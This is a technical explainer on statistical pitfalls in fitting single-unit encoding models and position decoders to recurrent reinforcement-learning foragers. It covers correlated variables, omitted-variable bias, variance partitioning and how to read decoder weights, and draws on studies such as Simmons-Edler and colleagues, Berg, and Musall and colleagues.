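Percentages from different studies are hard to compare for the same reason. The 100% for position in Sarmashghi and colleagues' rat and the 71% for navigation in Hardcastle and colleagues' mice come from different brain areas, tests, thresholds and amounts of data. A comparison between two agents, or between an early and a late stage of training, needs the same number of episodes, the same range of steps and the same test for both.

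Effect sizes are more informative than a significance test, which can show only that the true value is unlikely to be zero. For the forager, the researcher can plot the held-out $R^2$ of every unit that varies, including those below zero, and report the median and the number of units above a few fixed values, such as 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2. Resampling whole episodes gives an error range for each score. For unit 137, latitude might predict 12% of the variance in new arenas, with a range of 8% to 15%.

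## Separating behavioural variables that move together

Suppose latitude predicts 12% of unit 137's variance in new arenas, and the score passes an episode-swap test. The association is then real, but the unit may be responding to another variable that changes with latitude. Such correlations are common in a forager's data because the agent chooses where to go and when.

### Correlations that the agent creates

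The forager walks away from its starting point to find cows and eats when it reaches them, so its position is correlated with its hunger. It moves toward whatever it is seeking, so its heading is correlated with its goal. If it lingers near cows, predators will usually catch up with it close to food. These correlations come from the policy and the arena, and a different policy would produce different ones in the same network.

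Foraging still gives a researcher more behavioural variables to work with than a simpler task does. In the Simons Foundation's *In Foraging Tasks, New Opportunities to Study the Brain’s Complexity*, the neuroscientist Karel Svoboda points out that if an animal can only lick left or right, neurons in many brain regions will seem to correlate with the choice. Richer behaviour gives "more to regress against". But the extra variables help only if they vary somewhat independently. *Acquisition of non-olfactory encoding improves odour discrimination in olfactory cortex* describes the limiting case, in which two events always occur the same interval apart. No regression can then separate a neuron's response to one event from its response to the other.

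### One unit and two variables

Take a unit whose activity rises with the agent's distance from water, $x_1$, and does not depend on its thirst, $x_2$. The agent drinks at a lake and gets thirstier as it walks away, so the two variables have a correlation of 0.8. With everything scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, let the unit's activity be

$$h = 0.7\,x_1 + e, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(e) = 0.51$$

where $e$ is unrelated to both variables. The unit's correlation with distance is $r_1 = 0.7$, and its correlation with thirst is $r_2 = 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$. For scaled variables, the weight in a one-variable regression equals the correlation, and $R^2$ is its square. A regression on thirst alone therefore gives a weight of 0.56 and an $R^2$ of 0.31, although thirst has no effect on the unit.

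With both variables in the model and a correlation of $\rho = 0.8$ between them, the least-squares weights are

$$\beta_1 = \frac{r_1 - \rho r_2}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{0.7 - 0.448}{0.36} = 0.7, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{r_2 - \rho r_1}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{0.56 - 0.56}{0.36} = 0$$

The joint $R^2$ is $\beta_1 r_1 + \beta_2 r_2 = 0.49$. Dropping thirst leaves it at 0.49, so thirst has a unique contribution of zero. Dropping distance lowers it to 0.31, so the unique contribution of distance is 0.18. The remaining 0.31 is shared, so either variable alone could predict it.

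| | Distance from water | Thirst |
|---|---|---|
| Weight alone | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| $R^2$ alone | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Weight in the joint model | 0.70 | 0 |
| Unique contribution | 0.18 | 0 |
| Shared by both | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The joint weight on thirst is exactly zero only without a penalty. A ridge penalty equal to a quarter of the number of steps gives weights of 0.46 and 0.15, because spreading the weight over two correlated columns lowers the sum of squared weights. The penalty affects unique contributions less. Refitting with the same penalty gives thirst a unique contribution of −0.002.

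A common check for correlated predictors is the variance inflation factor,

$$\mathrm{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1-R_j^2}$$

where $R_j^2$ is the score from predicting variable $j$ with the other predictors. Here $R_j^2 = 0.8^2 = 0.64$ and the factor is 2.8. The usual rule of thumb is to worry above 10, which for two variables means a correlation above about 0.95, so this pair passes easily. Even at a correlation of 0.94 the factor would be only 8.6, and thirst alone would have an $R^2$ of 0.43.

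The variance inflation factor measures how much the correlation between variables increases the variance of the estimated weights. With 100 independent samples, the standard error of each weight in the joint fit is 0.12, compared with 0.07 if the variables were uncorrelated. The factor doesn't measure how much of an omitted variable's effect is attributed to the variable left in the model. The regression on thirst alone has no other predictors, so the factor is 1, its best possible value, even though the whole weight of 0.56 is spurious.

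### What the shared part belongs to

Schultheiß, Oota and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Variance Partitioning and the Residual Method for Interpreting Brain Recordings*, define the shared part by the same arithmetic:

$$R^2_{\text{shared}} = R^2_{1} + R^2_{2} - R^2_{1\text{ and }2}$$

This quantity is shared by the two variables, and the scores alone don't show how much of it comes from each. In the example, all of it comes from distance, but we know that only because the unit was built that way. The joint weights also indicate distance, but they are reliable only if the model has the right form and includes every relevant variable.

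Consider a second unit that has a correlation of 0.6 with both distance and thirst. The joint $R^2$ is 0.40, of which each variable uniquely contributes 0.04 and 0.32 is shared. The unit might depend equally on the two variables, with a weight of 0.33 on each. It might instead depend only on a third quantity that distance and thirst both track imperfectly, such as the time since the agent left the lake. Both explanations give the same scores and weights.

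The shared part can be negative, so it isn't a slice of the unit's variance. Suppose a chasing predator's latitude has a correlation of 0.8 with the agent's, and a unit exactly follows the difference between the two. Each latitude alone has an $R^2$ of 0.1, while together they reach 1. The formula gives a shared part of −0.8 and a unique contribution of 0.9 for each latitude.

Schultheiß and colleagues compared this calculation, called variance partitioning, with the residual method, which subtracts from one variable whatever the other can predict and then fits the unit to the remainder. With least squares, the two methods agree on the example, since the part of distance that thirst can't predict accounts for 18% of the unit's variance. With ridge regression, the subtraction is incomplete. When the penalty is a quarter of the number of steps, the thirst residual still contains enough information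 about distance to predict 3% of the unit's variance, so thirst seems to contribute independently.

This problem appeared in a study that used brain scans of people reading stories. The meanings of the words predicted activity in the visual cortex, probably because meaning was correlated with what the words looked like on the screen. Controlling for letter counts removed most of this effect under every method. Controlling instead for the visual motion of the text left the largest apparent effect of meaning under the ridge version of the residual method and the smallest under variance partitioning. In the study's simulations, though, variance partitioning slightly overestimated the true unique contribution.

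In *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019) used unique contributions to separate a task from the movements that accompany it. Their mice saw a light or heard clicks on one side and then licked the water spout on that side. They imaged activity across the surface of the cortex and fitted it with ridge regression. The predictors were task variables, movements the task required (such as licking), movements it did not (such as whisking), and video of the face and body. To measure a unique contribution, they shuffled one variable or group of variables in time and measured how much the held-out $R^2$ fell. They later applied the same model to over 13,000 single neurons.

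| Share of variance predicted | Cortex, alone | Cortex, unique | Single neurons, alone | Single neurons, unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task variables | 17.6% | 2.9% | 12.3% | 1.8% |
| Required movements | 17.3% | 3.6% | 10.7% | 1.2% |
| Other movements | 38.3% | 17.8% | 32.6% | 21.2% |
| Full model | 41.2% | | 37.0% | |

For the cortex as a whole, movements could also account for 14.7 of the 17.6 percentage points of variance that the task variables predicted. Musall and colleagues treat the score of a variable alone as an upper bound on its information and its unique contribution as a lower bound, so the remaining 2.9 points are a lower bound for the task, which may account for more. These bounds are useful when variables mostly duplicate each other, but they fail for a unit like the one that follows the difference in latitude, where the lower bound is 0.9 and the upper bound is 0.1.

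A variable's unique contribution also depends on which other variables are in the model. Time within the trial predicted much of the cortical activity on its own but added almost nothing to the full model, because other task variables could reproduce it. If a researcher logs the forager's distance from water in both cells and meters, each column will have a unique contribution of zero, however strongly the unit depends on distance. Removing such variables as a group when measuring their contribution avoids the problem.

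Sometimes the researcher has to decide which of several correlated variables to credit with the activity they all predict. Video of a mouse also shows it licking and whisking, so Musall and colleagues removed from the video columns whatever the other movement variables and certain task events could predict. Any activity that both the video and those other variables could explain was then attributed to the other variables. *Anterior cingulate cortex mixes retrospective cognitive signals and ongoing movement signatures* used a similar model to test whether signals about earlier trials merely reflected the animals' posture and movements, and concluded that posture and movements could not fully explain them.

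The overlap can grow with practice. Musall and colleagues followed four mice through ten weeks of training and found that movements the task didn't require became rarer and more closely aligned with task events. An expert forager may similarly settle into regular routes and habits, which would shrink the unique contributions of position and hunger even if no unit changed how it responds to them.

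### When nobody logged the variable

So far the right variable, distance to water, has been available to the model, but ForageWorld's logs don't include it. The researcher would have only thirst, with its weight of 0.56 and $R^2$ of 0.31. That $R^2$ would hold up in new arenas where the agent behaves the same way, and thirst from other episodes would predict the unit less well than thirst from the same episode.

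No statistic computed from these data could reveal the error. Compare the unit with one that really does depend on thirst:

$$h' = 0.56\,x_2 + e', \qquad \mathrm{Var}(e') = 0.69$$

If the variables are normally distributed and the rows are independent, thirst and activity have the same joint distribution for both units, so every $p$-value, residual plot and held-out score also has the same distribution for both. The timing of the activity in a real recording might help distinguish the units, but a hidden variable with suitable timing could always account for that timing.

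Stevenson (2018), in *Omitted Variable Bias in GLMs of Neural Spiking Activity*, gives the general result for linear regression. If $X$ holds the recorded variables and $X_h$ the hidden ones, with true weights $\beta$ and $\beta_h$, the estimate is on average

$$\beta + (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top X_h\,\beta_h$$

The second term is the bias, which is the weights for predicting the hidden variables from the recorded ones, multiplied by the hidden variables' effect on the neuron. In the example it is $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$, which is the entire weight on thirst. Collecting more data only makes the estimate of this wrong value more precise. Stevenson notes that regularization won't generally remove the bias, and that the problem also affects machine-learning models that predict better.

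Stevenson measured the effect by fitting neurons with and without variables that researchers usually omit. In one of his three cases, which closely resembles the forager, a rat foraged in an open arena while electrodes recorded 68 place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire in particular locations. The rat's speed and heading varied with its position, and many of the cells also responded to speed and heading. Adding these two variables did not systematically shift the cells' preferred places, but it reduced the strength of their tuning to position by 9% on average and by 27% in one example cell.

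In the motor cortex of a monkey reaching for targets, adding speed to the model reduced the estimated tuning to direction by 3% on average, but the change differed widely among the 81 neurons. In the visual cortex of an anaesthetized monkey, adding the activity of the other recorded neurons reduced the estimated tuning to a moving pattern's direction by 15%. These biases are much smaller than the one in the example, where the tuning is entirely false. However, Stevenson could estimate only the biases due to the variables he had, and he warns that other relevant variables may be missing.

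Judging variables by their effect on prediction doesn't solve the problem. *Recurrent interactions can explain the variance in single trial responses* takes this approach for neurons in the visual cortex, on the grounds that the weights would change if the model included the missing variables. But each variable's unique contribution to prediction would change too. Removing thirst lowers $R^2$ by 0.31 when the model leaves out distance, but doesn't lower it when distance is included.

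Measuring a variable badly leaves part of it out of the model, and a correlated variable can then get credit for the missing part. Suppose the logs contain a rough version of distance from water that has a correlation of only 0.8 with the true distance, and that its errors are unrelated to thirst. The rough distance and thirst then predict the unit equally well, with a correlation of 0.56 each, and both get a joint weight of 0.34. Thirst now has a unique contribution of 0.07, even though the unit does not depend on it. Forward selection, which Chericoni and colleagues used to choose among position maps, would be as likely to pick thirst first as distance. Coarse position bins can cause the same error in the forager, because variables correlated with position can still carry information that the bins lose.

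With a logit link, omitting a variable can lower the fitted weight on the recorded one even when the two are unrelated. Let the weighted sum be $2x + 2u$, where $x$ and $u$ are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. If the researcher omits $u$, the expected rescaled activity at $x = 1$ is the average of $\sigma(4)$ and $\sigma(0)$, or 0.74. The fitted weight on $x$ is therefore 1.05 instead of 2. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls this underestimation non-collapsibility. Under an identity link, the weight would stay at 2.

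The researcher can calculate how strong a hidden variable would have to be to remove the weight on thirst. Economists and statisticians call the regression without the hidden variable the "short" regression and the one with it the "long" regression. *Long Story Short* (2021) uses these terms in extending the theory of this bias to nonlinear models. For the weight on thirst to fall to zero in the long regression, the hidden variable's correlation with thirst times its correlation with the unit must equal 0.56, the unit's correlation with thirst. Neither correlation can exceed 1, so both must be at least 0.56. Distance from water meets this condition, with a correlation of 0.8 with thirst and 0.7 with the unit. If the unit's correlation with thirst were only 0.1, two correlations of 0.32 would be enough, and many unlogged variables could qualify.

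Data collected under a different policy can expose the problem. Suppose an earlier version of the agent wandered more, so that distance and thirst had a correlation of 0.2. Fitting the same unit would give a weight on thirst of 0.14 and an $R^2$ of 0.02. A researcher comparing the two versions might report that thirst tuning emerged with training, when only the agent's behaviour had changed.

### Designing the correlation away

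A better remedy is to collect data in which the variables do not always move together. *A framework for disentangling spatial and visual neural representations* does this for position and vision, which are hard to separate because each place normally has its own view. Mice ran on a wheel through a virtual corridor 200 cm long. The corridor had two grating landmarks, two plaid landmarks, and a background texture that repeated at a different interval. On 8% of trials the second and third landmarks were swapped, and on another 16% one landmark was missing.

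The GLM for each neuron had 396 visual predictors, which specified where each feature appeared within an 80°-wide window of the animal's field of view. It also had 10 predictors for running speed and 100 for position along the corridor. The researchers first fitted vision and speed, then tested whether adding position improved the held-out likelihood. A neuron counted as spatial if the improvement was significant and made up more than 1% of the full model's gain over a constant firing rate. Any activity that either vision or position could explain therefore counted as visual.

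In a test on 2,444 simulated neurons, half of which had a spatial component, the method detected 48% of the spatial neurons and produced false positives in fewer than 1% of the others. Detection fell to 33% without the swapped and missing landmarks, and to 16% with a background that repeated every 104 cm instead of every 52 cm. Among 367 real neurons in the visual cortex, 76 (21%) had a significant spatial component. Some of the real sessions used the longer background, and simulations with the same mix of corridors detected about 31% of spatial neurons, so the true share could be up to three times as high.

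The false-positive rate comes from simulated neurons that depended only on visual features and speed, both of which the model includes, so it doesn't rule out an unmeasured variable that changes along the corridor, such as alertness. The researchers also had to keep the altered trials rare, because frequent changes might have led the mice to treat the corridor as a different place.

### Changing one thing in a simulator

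The simulator gives the forager's researcher more direct control. Since replaying an episode's observations through the frozen network reproduces unit 137's activity, replaying an edited copy gives the effect of the edit:

$$\Delta_t = h_t(o'_1, \dots, o'_t) - h_t(o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

During a replay, the agent's choices don't affect what it observes next, so every difference comes from the edit. If the agent were free to act, it might respond to greater thirst by walking to a lake, and the two variables would move together again.

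The drink level is part of the observation, so the researcher can change it and leave the rest of the scene alone. Doing so would not affect the example unit's activity. Moving the lake while keeping the drink level the same would change the activity by 0.7 standard deviations per standard deviation of distance. The researcher must move the lake in every earlier frame where it appeared, because the network may remember seeing it. An edit may also need to span many frames. If a unit's update gate stays at 0.01, changing a single frame produces 1% of the eventual effect, and changing 100 consecutive frames produces 63%.

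A researcher can separate what the agent sees from what it remembers by moving it without changing its hidden state. If the agent is placed in the north of the arena, it sees the view from there, but its hidden state still reflects its earlier route. A unit that responds to the view should change almost at once, while a unit that tracks position by adding up the agent's moves should keep its old value at first.

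A 2026 experiment used the method of changing one object to study an agent trained on Heist, a maze game in which the player collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red) to reach a gem. The agent's network had five convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers, with no recurrence. In normal play, the target is the blue key while most of the maze is locked and the gem once everything is open, so the target's identity is tied to the stage of the game.

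To break this link, the researchers put the agent at the base of a T-shaped maze and ran its policy once. At every step they made four versions of the observation, with a blue key, green key, red key or gem at the end of the same arm. The agent's position, the walls and the path were identical in all four. They then averaged the activity of each channel (one filter's output across the whole image). The same channels were active for all four objects, but at different levels. During the run, the activity for different objects rose and fell together, with average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in two of the later convolutional layers.

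The differences in level must come from the object, since nothing else changed. But the four objects also look different, so the differences could be responses to color or shape rather than to the object's role as the target. The high correlations are weaker evidence of a shared code. The four observations differ only in a small patch, and much of the activity would have changed in the same way even without a shared code.

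A researcher can apply the method to the forager by running several copies of the network in parallel. All the copies follow one agent's path, but one observes a cow where another observes a predator, and each keeps its own hidden state throughout. Doing the same with animals would require several with identical brains and histories.

The drawback is that the agent may never encounter a scene like the edited one, and the scene may evoke activity that never normally occurs. The forager has to be beside water to drink, so it is never far from a lake just after drinking. Suppose the researcher sets distance to two standard deviations above average and thirst to two below. The difference between them is then more than six standard deviations from its mean. A unit that does not respond to thirst in ordinary play might respond strongly here, but that would be weak evidence about its normal tuning.

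Smaller edits are safer. If distance is set half a standard deviation above average and thirst half a standard deviation below, the difference between them is 1.6 standard deviations from its mean, which happens often enough in ordinary play. The researcher can also measure how far each edited hidden state is from the nearest one in the normal recordings, and compare that with the same distance for unedited states from held-out episodes. Checking each unit's range separately isn't enough, because all 512 values can be ordinary even if the network has never produced them together.

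## What single-unit fits in trained agents have reported

Unit 137 is an invented example, but the 512-unit forager is real, and its developers ran three kinds of regression on it. A choice GLM predicts which food patches the agent returns to, ridge decoders predict its position from all 512 units, and per-unit GLMs predict each unit's activity from position bins. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give detailed results for the choice GLM and the decoders. Only the per-unit GLMs could classify a unit like 137, and the team's 2026 blog post describes them in half a sentence and gives no numerical results.

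### Training, pruning and the position loss

Each agent trained for 3 billion steps spread over 1,024 parallel copies of ForageWorld, which took one to two days on a single GPU. The standard network has about 6.5 million trainable parameters. The task seems to require a large recurrent layer, since agents learned much less well when the team cut the GRU to 64 units.

The team made two changes to this standard design that affect any fit to its units. One was pruning, which sets a network's smallest weights to zero. The team aimed to remove 90% of the weights because it puts the sparsity of biological brains at 70% to 94%. Pruned agents performed about as well as unpruned ones, and their position was easier to decode.

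The other change was the extra output head that reports the agent's position relative to its starting point. Its training loss is the squared distance between the predicted position $\hat p_t$ and the true one:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\lVert \hat p_t - p_t \rVert^2\big]$$

Training adds this term to the usual loss with a weight of 0.025. Simmons-Edler and colleagues tried several weights and chose one that balanced performance against the quality of position encoding, so they selected the agent partly for the property that the decoders later measured.

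The agents' behavior changed abruptly around training iteration 20,000, out of roughly 46,000. Before that, they mostly waited near their starting point, a behavior the team calls "fishing". Afterwards they travelled further, made tools more often and balanced food against water. The team interprets the change as the emergence of higher-level strategies. However, the standard settings also place pruning at step 20,000, so it may have contributed to the change in pruned agents. Checking when the change occurs in unpruned agents would help separate the two explanations.

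### What the choice GLM measured

The choice GLM classifies patches as chosen or not chosen, using the agent's history with each patch. Simmons-Edler and colleagues treated each choice as occurring 50 steps before the agent ate. The table lists the fitted weights except the intercept and the terms for individual agents.

| Patch history | Weight | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last visit | −0.598 | < 0.001 |
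| Cows seen | 0.531 | < 0.001 |
| Error in the agent's predicted position there | 0.095 | < 0.001 |
| Rate of predator encounters | −0.093 | < 0.001 |
| Rate of eating | −0.080 | 0.008 |
| Time spent there | −0.064 | 0.032 |
| Rate of drinking | 0.007 | 0.81 |

The agents preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows. If the predictors are standardized, as in a similar fit by Berg, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of cows seen multiplies the odds of a visit by $e^{0.531}$, or 1.7. The weight on time spent is negative, so the agents slightly avoided patches where they had stayed longer, but the paper's caption describes a mild preference for longer stays.

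The model's pseudo-$R^2$ is 0.12, in a version due to Cox and Snell:

$$R^2_{\text{CS}} = 1 - e^{-2g}$$

where $g$ is the gain in log-likelihood per row over a model that gives every row the same probability. A value of 0.12 corresponds to a gain of 0.064 nats. A forecaster who was right about 68% of the rows, and equally confident about each, would achieve the same gain.

About half the rows must be chosen patches and half rejected ones, judging from the published log-likelihood of −5,019. Subtracting the total gain of 510 gives about −5,530 for the constant model, which equals $7{,}978 \times \ln\tfrac{1}{2}$ and is possible only with a roughly even split. The paper calls the 7,978 rows decisions, but if the team paired each chosen patch with one rejected patch, there were 3,989 decisions. With an even split, this pseudo-$R^2$ can't exceed 0.75, and the deviance explained is 9%.

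A weak fit can still identify real preferences, and the two largest weights are 16 to 21 times their standard errors. The smaller weights are less certain because the standard errors are calculated as if every row were independent, although many rows come from the same episode and describe the same patches.

The model also leaves out the distance to each patch. An agent that moves at most one cell per step is usually close to a patch it visited recently, and 50 steps before a meal it is no more than about 50 cells from where it will eat. Some of the large weight on recency could therefore reflect distance, the kind of omitted-variable bias that made thirst look important in the earlier example. Berg's fit, for foragers with an LSTM, included both variables and found that the agents preferred patches that were close in space and in time, which makes it less likely that recency is only a substitute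 for distance. Berg's weights differ from this model's in other ways, since predators had no significant effect and longer stays made a return more likely.

### Decoding past and future positions

Unlike the choice GLM, the ridge decoders use the hidden state. For each time offset $k$, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a separate linear map from the 512 units to the agent's position relative to its starting point:

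$$\hat p_{t+k} = A_k h_t + b_k$$

Negative values of $k$ refer to past positions and positive values to future ones. The team trained each decoder on the first 75% of each episode, tested it on the last 25%, and compared its error with the agent's average displacement.

Berg's thesis shows why the team split episodes in chronological order. Berg first trained a decoder on a random 75% of the steps in one episode and tested it on the rest. It located the agent almost perfectly within ten steps of the present, but also implausibly well 1,000 steps away. Because neighboring hidden states are so similar, the decoder could in effect identify the time step and interpolate the agent's path. Using 30 episodes reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The error at long offsets rose to the baseline only with the chronological split.

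With this stricter split, a decoder could still predict the GRU forager's position better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. The same decoder worked across many arenas, so the position code can't depend entirely on one arena's landmarks. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that every arena has the same size and orientation, which gives the network a stable frame of reference.

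The agent trained by Simmons-Edler and colleagues moves slowly, so its current position predicts its future positions. If its position 50 steps later has a correlation of 0.9 with its current position, a hidden state containing only the current position predicts 81% of the variance in the later one. A decoder can therefore score well even if the network holds no information about the agent's next move. This makes the decoding of future positions weaker evidence of planning than Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest in their blog post, where they call it "a strong indicator of planning".

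A better test is to decode the displacement from the agent's current position to its future one, since knowing the current position no longer guarantees a good score. Berg did this for the pruned LSTM agent with the position head. The error stayed close to the baseline for most offsets and fell slightly below it only for the past 20 steps. Simmons-Edler and colleagues likewise found that decoding position relative to the agent was at chance level in the GRU. These results give little support to the claim that the hidden state contains a route, although a linear decoder may miss a plan stored in another form.

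### What the position loss contributed

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that reward curves alone can't explain what an agent has learned, and that neuroscience offers tested methods for finding out. These methods require only a network whose internal state changes over time, so they could be used on many other agents. The team also sees ForageWorld as useful for validating new analyses before paying for animal experiments. On AI safety, they argue that people need to know what increasingly complex agents are doing and why.

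Simmons-Edler and colleagues combine behavior with neural activity most clearly in their analysis of the position loss. Agents trained without this loss did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. The reward curves did not explain the drop, but decoding suggested a possible explanation, because the agents' position was no longer decodable above chance. The researchers concluded that the reinforcement learning objective alone had not taught the network to encode position, and that this limited it in large arenas.

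The same comparison weakens any claim that the forager developed a map because it needed to find food. A linear decoder of current position (an offset of zero) does much the same task as the position head, with newly fitted weights, so its success shows that the position training worked. The post's remark that the model "lacks any training objective for planning" is correct, but the model did have one for position. Because the agent's position changes slowly, that training also helps in decoding future positions.

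The agents without the position loss also moved much like the others, so they evidently didn't need a linearly decodable position to move that way. They might have followed landmarks, remembered directions to individual patches, or stored position in a form that ridge regression can't decode. The experiments don't distinguish these possibilities.

An earlier, less clear-cut result appears in the longer text of the conference abstract by Badman and colleagues, which Berg's thesis reprints. LSTM foragers trained without the position loss had a "noisier" internal map rather than none. The abstract doesn't describe how the team split the data for its decoders. If the split was random, interpolation along the agent's path could account for some of the apparent map. In Berg's later comparison, which used the chronological split, the agent trained without the loss had not learned an accurate representation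 of position.

For a unit like 137, the simplest check is to compare the distribution of per-unit scores in agents trained with and without the loss.

### The missing per-unit results

The blog post doesn't give the per-unit GLMs' position bin size, response distribution, score or threshold, or the percentage of units that encoded position. The paper's preprint has GLM results only for patch choice. In the longer conference abstract, the team says it was still comparing single-unit encoding profiles in pruned and unpruned networks.

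Even a published percentage would be hard to interpret without the threshold and the amount of data. For this agent, the team would also need to state whether the network was pruned and whether it had the position head.

Berg's thesis comes closest to a per-unit result. According to its abstract, GLMs and decoding showed that a small subset of units carries most of the spatial information in pruned agents with the position head. But the GLM in the thesis predicts patch choice, so the evidence about units comes entirely from the decoders.

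For each unit $i$, Berg multiplied the size of its decoder weight by the standard deviation of its activity:

$$C_i = |A_i|\,\sigma_i$$

A unit's contribution measures how much its fluctuations move the decoder's prediction. Most units had contributions near zero and a few had large ones, and this concentration was greatest in the pruned agents with the position head. Berg decoded position again using only the 50 units with the largest contributions, about 10% of the network, and the error was almost as low as with all 512 units. Decoding from the 50 units with the smallest contributions was no better than chance.

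### Why a decoder weight is not tuning

A large contribution to a decoder doesn't mean that a unit is tuned to the decoded variable. Take two units that both respond to the light level $s$, only one of which also responds to latitude $x$:

$$h_1 = x + s, \qquad h_2 = s$$

Suppose latitude and light are independent, with variances of 1 and 4. (Dividing everything by ten would bring the activity into a GRU's range without changing any $R^2$.) The best decoder for latitude is $h_1 - h_2$, which recovers latitude exactly. The second unit gets a weight of −1 because subtracting its activity removes the light signal from the first unit.

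| | $h_1 = x + s$ | $h_2 = s$ |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ of an encoding model with latitude | 0.2 | 0 |
| Decoder weight | 1 | −1 |
| Berg's contribution, $\lvert A_i\rvert\,\sigma_i$ | 2.24 | 2.00 |

The contributions are almost equal, although the second unit has no tuning to latitude. Removing it would lower the decoder's $R^2$ from 1 to 0.2, so a test that drops units would also make this unit look like an important spatial unit.

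The reverse error is also possible. If a third unit equals $h_1$ plus a little independent noise, an encoding model of that unit has an $R^2$ of nearly 0.2, but an unpenalized decoder gives the unit a weight of zero because the first two units already determine latitude exactly.

Haufe and colleagues (2014) described this problem for brain imaging and showed how to convert decoder weights into a form that can be interpreted. The conversion multiplies the weights $w$ by the covariance matrix of the units, $\Sigma_h$, and divides by the variance of the decoder's output:

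$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat x)} = \frac{1}{1}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The result is the slope of each unit's activity on the decoded latitude, which is correctly zero for the second unit. When the decoder is imperfect, these slopes describe how activity varies with the decoder's estimate rather than with the true latitude, so a researcher who has logged the true position can get the answer more directly by fitting an encoding model to each unit.

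Despite this problem, the failure to decode position from Berg's bottom 50 units suggests that none of them had a strong linear relation to position that held up in the test data. A decoder using such a unit alone should have beaten chance. The top 50 units were enough to decode position, but some of them may only be cancelling signals in the others.

The comparison also leaves out the 412 units in the middle. Many of them could carry copies of the same position signal, in which case the top 50 would be enough to decode position without holding most of the information about it. Decoding from those 412 units would test this, as would decoding from several random sets of 50. Berg calls the comparison a lesion analysis, but units were removed only from the decoder's input, and the agent kept all of them while it acted.

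Researchers have used decoder weights to describe similar agents in conflicting ways. Berg reports that in the pruned LSTM, the same units often contributed to decoding both past and future positions, with less overlap in the unpruned network. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that pruned GRU agents separated past from future more clearly, especially at longer offsets. The two architectures may really differ, but decoder weights can also change with the noise shared between units, even if every unit's tuning stays the same.

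### Adding a grid-cell module

Berg also tested whether the forager would use a ready-made spatial code. A continuous attractor network is a sheet of units wired so that a single bump of activity persists and moves across it in response to a velocity signal. The sheet wraps around at its edges, so as an animal or agent moves, each unit becomes active at regularly spaced places, in a hexagonal pattern like that of grid cells in the entorhinal cortex.

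Berg connected several of these sheets to the LSTM. The sheets had little effect on the agents' performance and did not improve position decoding. How the agents used them depended on where the velocity signal came from.

In the first design, the agent's last action moved the bump at speeds that training could adjust. The bump's position therefore reflected the agent's movements by construction, so the agent would not have discovered a hexagonal map in a sheet by foraging. Training raised the speeds so much that many maps lost their clear spatial structure. One LSTM unit had a correlation of 0.53 with a unit in a sheet, but some correlation was likely because the sheets fed directly into the LSTM. Berg notes that the LSTM units most closely tied to the sheets were not the ones that contributed most to decoding position.

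In the second design, the velocity came from the LSTM's hidden state, so the sheets could represent something other than position. When Berg passed the signal through a tanh, training pushed the output to its limits and the bump moved at a constant speed, whatever the agent did. Without the tanh, some velocities exceeded 20, enough to carry the bump around the sheet more than once in one step. A fixed random mapping kept the speeds moderate.

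Berg found weak correlations between the sheets and the distance to predators that shoot arrows, and suggests that the sheets might encode a "threat space". The significance test treated 8,002 time steps as independent, so any correlation beyond ±0.022 counted as significant. But correlations between unrelated signals as slow as those in the earlier calculation have a standard deviation of about 0.11 over that many steps. The predator result would need to pass a test that allows for slow signals, such as swapping episodes, to count as evidence of a code.

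### What researchers did with other agents

*Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) did fit single units, in a simpler foraging task where an agent with an LSTM chooses when to leave a depleting patch. In monkeys doing a similar task, neurons in the cingulate cortex increase their activity more steeply before early departures than before late ones. To look for the same pattern in the agent, the study sorted patch visits into four groups by leaving time. It regressed the slope of a unit's activity on the group number at each time step.

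For the study's example unit, the slope was significantly steeper before earlier departures on 19 consecutive steps. At step 20, the slope was 0.0174 lower for each later departure group ($p < 0.001$). The regression is an encoding model, although it has only one predictor.

That predictor is the agent's own later behavior, which the network produces from its hidden state. The fit is therefore evidence that the unit's activity anticipates leaving, but it can't show whether the rise causes the departure or accompanies activity in other units that does. The results at the 19 steps are not independent, because they come from the same visits and a recurrent unit's activity changes gradually. The study found most of the same results in a principal component, a weighted combination of units, that accounted for about 14% of the variability in the LSTM layer, so the pattern is unlikely to be peculiar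 to one unit.

*Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory* (2021) mapped the activity of single units but used the maps to decode the robot's position. The robot navigated a simulated maze, and its network came from an evolutionary search instead of gradient-based training. The study divided the maze into 110 bins and averaged each of the 50 recurrent units' activity in each bin over 15 trials. It then took the 50 activity values from a bin in a new trial and found the bin with the most similar averages.

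An unpenalized GLM with one column per bin would give the same 110 averages for each unit. Scoring them on the five test trials would have given a held-out $R^2$ for every unit. Matching all 50 values at once instead measures how well the population distinguishes places, and a few informative units could account for most of the success.

Merel and colleagues mainly compared whole populations of units in their virtual rodent. *Dissecting Zebrafish Hunting Behavior using Deep Reinforcement Learning trained RNNs* describes an agent that hunts like a larval fish. According to its abstract, the network's dynamics "robustly encode" the hunting state and the predicted location of prey, even when the prey is briefly out of sight. The abstract doesn't give the method behind this claim. "Encode" could refer to single-unit fits, but researchers also use the word for variables decoded from a population.

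| Study | Analysis of the network | Encoding models of single units |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Ridge decoders of position; GLMs on position bins | Described in the post, without results |
| Berg | Ridge decoders and their weights; correlations with attractor sheets | No |
| *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* | Regression of activity slopes on leaving time; principal components | Yes, with one predictor |
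| *Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory* | Average activity per bin, used to decode location | Maps, used only for decoding |
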